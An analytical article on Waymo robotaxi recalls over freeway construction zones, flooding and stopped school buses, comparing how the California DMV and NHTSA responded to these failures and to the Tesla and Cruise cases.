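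The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because vehicles kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV told KQED that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing.

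Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters were "largely isolated incidents" and had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to serve city streets and to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo and the DMV may both be describing the same pattern accurately. Of the 13 entries in Waymo's June report, 12 are from just two days. Few closures caused trouble, but where one did, vehicle after vehicle made the same mistake. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes a similar case from December 2023, when a Waymo vehicle hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and a second Waymo vehicle hit the same truck minutes later.

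On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one again over closed freeway lanes and the other over vehicles that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, cites a report of 3,871, which may have been confused with the June recall's identical figure. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that 11 entries into closed lanes led to the new freeway recall.

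To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Potter says the department wants proof that the vehicles reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In effect, this is a minimum requirement imposed after deployment. The DMV has set no timetable.

Waymo had voluntarily imposed a similar restriction in the spring. On 20 April, an empty vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it kept them away from places and weather with a raised risk of flooding, in effect narrowing their operational design domain pending a software fix. NHTSA accepted the filing but told Waymo to supply the missing description of the final remedy.

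### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report, although there had been no crash. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

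According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its vehicles are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that went to most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicts what others will do. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the system determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

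Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the recall took the 3,067 robotaxis off the road, but Waymo's filing describes only a software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, because it considered the fixes sufficient. The Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes that school year.

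Less than two months after the fix, a Waymo vehicle in Austin passed another school bus, in daylight on a clear, dry morning. The vehicle first stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove on. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

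On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025.

This is weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, whereas the period afterwards includes roughly 40 weeks of school. Even if weekly incidents had fallen by three-quarters, slightly more than half of the total would still have come after the fix. Publicity may also have led people to report more incidents. To judge whether the remedy helped, NHTSA would need the rate of incidents per encounter with a bus. Even a large improvement might not be enough, because the law requires a vehicle to stop for every bus.

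In four of these recalls, for the pole, the flood, the freeway lanes and the school buses, Waymo describes vehicles that, at least some of the time, detected a hazard but gave it the wrong priority. The vehicle gave too little weight to the pole, slowed for water when it should have stopped, treated a closed lane as the lesser danger, or gave a bus's progress priority over its stop arm. A test that measured only detection range would not have caught these faults.

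### What predicts a severe response

Three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding the vehicles unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting the incident. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation. Waymo said its vehicle had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

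| Failure | Harm | Authority's reasoning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: utility pole, gates and chains, 2022–24 | No injuries in these collisions | Clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid | Investigation; recalls of 672 and 1,212 vehicles; case closed |
| Tesla Autopilot: emergency vehicles and other obstacles, 2018–23 | 14 deaths in frontal crashes | Drivers had time to react, and the system did too little to keep them attentive | Recall of about 2 million vehicles; recall query |
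| Cruise: pedestrian dragged, 2023 | Serious injury | Unsafe vehicles and misleading information | California suspends driverless permits |
| Waymo: school buses, 2025–26 | No collisions | Breach of traffic law near children; incidents after the fix | Investigation; recall of 3,067 vehicles; recall query |
| Waymo: child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor injuries | Collision near a school at drop-off time | Preliminary evaluation |
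| Waymo: flooded road, 2026 | No injuries reported | Possible loss of control | Recall of 3,791 vehicles; Waymo limits where and when they drive |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes, April and May 2026 | No injuries reported | Higher risk of a crash | Recall of 3,871 vehicles; Waymo pauses freeway driving |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes and police traffic break, November 2026 | No injuries or collisions in the construction zone | Imminent hazard; repetition after corrective action | California bans driverless freeway driving; new recall |

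Injury does not reliably predict how strictly authorities respond. The deadliest failure in the table led to a recall that left Autopilot in use, and the freeway ban followed incidents in which nobody was hurt. The Cruise case is the strongest evidence that injury matters, but the DMV also accused the company of dishonesty, so it is hard to say how much the injury mattered by itself.

A visible hazard gives the authority a reason to investigate, as NHTSA stated in 2024. But nearly every failure in the table involved something visible, including those where the authority closed its file, so visibility does little to explain why some responses were more severe than others.

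Authorities seem to need less evidence to act when a vehicle breaks a plain traffic rule. NHTSA opened the school-bus case after one incident without a crash, but had 22 incidents when it opened the case about gates and chains. When there is a clear rule, the agency doesn't have to work out what a competent driver would have done. Both cases led to a software recall, so breaking the rule did not result in a harsher remedy.

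Authorities respond most severely when a failure recurs after the company has claimed to fix it. Sixteen collisions with gates and chains led only to a recall, and the last of them happened before the update had reached the whole fleet. NHTSA examined the problem again when Teslas kept crashing after their update, and when Waymo vehicles kept passing school buses. California imposed its ban after a second round of corrections had failed. Authorities appear to let a company repair a first failure, but to take a recurrence as evidence that they cannot rely on its repairs.

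Even so, when failures recurred after a fix, authorities only sent a query in the school-bus case but imposed a ban in the freeway case. One likely reason is that California had issued a permit that it could restrict, while Texas did not yet require one when Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop. The danger also differs, because a vehicle at 65 mph has 66 times the kinetic energy of one at 8 mph, and road workers have little protection from it. There are too few cases, most of them about one company, to separate the effect of repetition from that of the authority's powers or the potential harm.

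When authorities wait for a failure to recur before acting, people remain exposed to the danger. California imposed its ban seven months after the first freeway incident in Waymo's June report, and during that time driverless vehicles repeatedly entered lanes where people were working.
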